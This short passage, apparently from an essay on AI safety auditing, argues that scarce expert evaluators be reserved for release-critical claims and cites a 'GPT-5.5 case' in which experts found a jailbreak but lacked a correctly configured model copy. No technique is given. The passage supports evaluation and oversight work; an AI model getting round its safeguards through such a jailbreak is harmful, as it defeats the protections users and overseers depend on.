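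Developers and governments would do better to reserve the scarce experts for claims that a release depends on, such as a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that repaired safeguards now hold. Less specialised auditors could check the rest, including whether the tested version is the one on sale. In the GPT-5.5 case, the experts had already done the difficult part by finding the jailbreak, but they still needed a correctly configured copy of the model and a few more days.
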